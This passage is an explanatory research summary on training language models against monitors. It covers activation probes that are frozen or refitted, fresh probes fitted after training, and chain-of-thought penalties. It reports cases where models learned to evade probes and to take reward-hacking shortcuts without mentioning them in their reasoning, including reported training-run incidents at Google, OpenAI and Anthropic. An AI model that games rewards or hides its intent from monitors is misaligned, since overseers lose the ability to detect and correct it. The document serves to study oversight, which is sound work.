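The method also compared well with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard technique that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. On Mistral, refitted probes balanced safety and usefulness better than DPO when data were scarce, and about as well with 5,000 pairs. On Llama, DPO resisted one kind of automated attack better, while the probes gave much more protection against prompts that supply the first words of a compliant answer. None of these attacks targeted the probes, and according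 to the study, earlier attacks designed to defeat activation-based defences have succeeded.

### Whether a new probe still works

Training against a probe might also have made the harmfulness undetectable by any other probe. To test this, the researchers fitted linear probes from scratch to the trained models. The table shows their AUROC at the best layer, on 250 held-out examples of each class.

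| Model trained against | Mistral: harmfulness | Llama: harmfulness | Qwen: honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 | – |
| Linear probe, refitted | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 16 non-linear probes, frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 | – |
| 16 non-linear probes, refitted | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The new probes worked almost as well as before, even on models that had evaded a frozen probe. Training against a linear probe changed their AUROC by at most 0.01. Training against the non-linear group lowered it by 0.02 or 0.03 in all four harmfulness cases. Results on three other sets of examples were similar, and the largest loss was 0.06.

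However, the main test used stored texts that the trained models had not written, so it shows only that a model's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless text when the model reads it. Monitoring a deployed model is harder, because the monitor has to catch the cases where the model still misbehaves, and those may be the ones that were hardest for the probe to detect. The AUROC is also a poor guide to performance at the operating point, as the tests by Shire and Kim showed.

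### A counterexample loop without a verifier

Refitting the probe resembles counterexample-guided training of barrier functions, except that the counterexamples come from the model's own training instead of a verifier. That training produces activations that the probe misclassifies as harmless, and refitting moves the probe's boundary to exclude them.

Without a verifier, nothing can show that the search is complete. The researchers stopped after a fixed number of steps and picked the checkpoint with the best scores. If gradient descent doesn't find a way to evade the probe in 50 steps, it might still find one in 5,000, and a human attacker might find one that gradient descent never would. Nobody has the exact definition of harmful text that a verifier for this loop would need.

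The refitting step is also weaker than its counterpart in the counterexample loop because it refits the probe to the same 1,500 labelled answers every time, whereas the loop adds each violation to the training data. If the model learned to represent its own harmful answers differently from the stored ones, refitting would not correct the probe's resulting errors. The fall in StrongREJECT scores suggests that this did not happen on a large scale here. A developer who expects longer training could label a sample of the model's new answers after each round and add them to the data.

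### A penalty on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. Another language model can read this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to pass a programming task's tests without solving the task. Researchers call such shortcuts *reward hacking*. In 2025, OpenAI reported that models often state these plans openly, but can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving under strong supervision of their reasoning.

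Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can easily teach it to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns an average reward of 0.3, a shortcut earns 1, and mentioning the shortcut subtracts 0.5. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 0.5 and one it doesn't mention earns 1, so training favours silence. Raising the penalty to 2 makes mentioned shortcuts worse than honest work, but unmentioned ones still earn the most.

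Google accidentally trained a model against its own monitor in a run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), where a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, hacking-related language in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

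If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned openly fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its language alone would have seen a large improvement, even though its behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the amount of language about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed such language. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which may have happened because shortcuts earned reward.

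Other companies have made the same mistake, with less visible results. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read a draft and persuaded OpenAI to change it. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* argues that outsiders should check whether companies' evidence supports their safety claims. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the model's reasoning to the same kind of pressure, and that this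 was at least the second such incident at Anthropic.

### Should developers train on monitoring signals?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should never train a model against its own monitor, which he called "the most forbidden technique". On this view, developers should train on a model's outputs and use monitors only to observe it, so that training doesn't reward the model for evading them. Training against a monitor can destroy the evidence that something is wrong, a concern that Google's run and the frozen-probe results both support. OpenAI still aims to keep chains of thought out of its training rewards because it expects enough pressure to degrade them eventually, even though including them by accident did no clear damage.

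The opposing view is that an adaptive monitor can improve behaviour that outputs alone do not reveal. A model may learn to produce answers that only look good to a grader, and a signal from its activations could make this harder. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) thinks the technique could be very helpful and that failing to research it would be a mistake, but does not know whether using it in the most advanced models would do more good than harm. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the answer, goes further and wants to use these tools to shape what a model learns from each training example.

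The experimental results are consistent with each other. Training against a fixed monitor encourages evasion, and refitting the monitor prevented most of it in short training runs on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The Google run did not use refitting, so it provides little evidence about adaptive monitors. But refitting may work less well on written reasoning than on activations. A model has to process the meaning of a harmful request in order to answer it, which leaves traces in its activations that a new probe can find. But it can often leave a sentence out of its written reasoning and still give the same answer, and refitting the monitor can't recover the missing sentence.

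Developers who train a model against monitors can keep some monitors out of the training loss and use them only for checking. These held-out monitors lose their value if developers repeatedly discard the runs that fail and try again. If a held-out monitor catches 90% of badly behaved models and a developer independently trains 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 88%. Adjusting a robot's controller until it passes a fixed test creates the same problem.

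A longer experiment could settle much of the dispute. It would need misbehaviour that researchers can measure without the monitor, such as programming shortcuts that hidden tests expose. They could train a model against refitted monitors for thousands of steps, then measure how often it still misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the held-out monitors detect at a fixed false-alarm rate. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes tests and a metric that could provide the second measurement for written reasoning.

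Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of its answers before this training and 2% afterwards, and that the held-out monitors detect 80% of cases at the start. If they still detect 80% at the end, undetected misbehaviour falls from 2% of answers to 0.4%, which would be a strong argument for training on monitors. If they detect only 10% at the end, undetected misbehaviour falls only to 1.8%. Detected misbehaviour would then fall from 8% of answers to 0.2%, so the developer would see a fortyfold improvement although total misbehaviour fell only fivefold.
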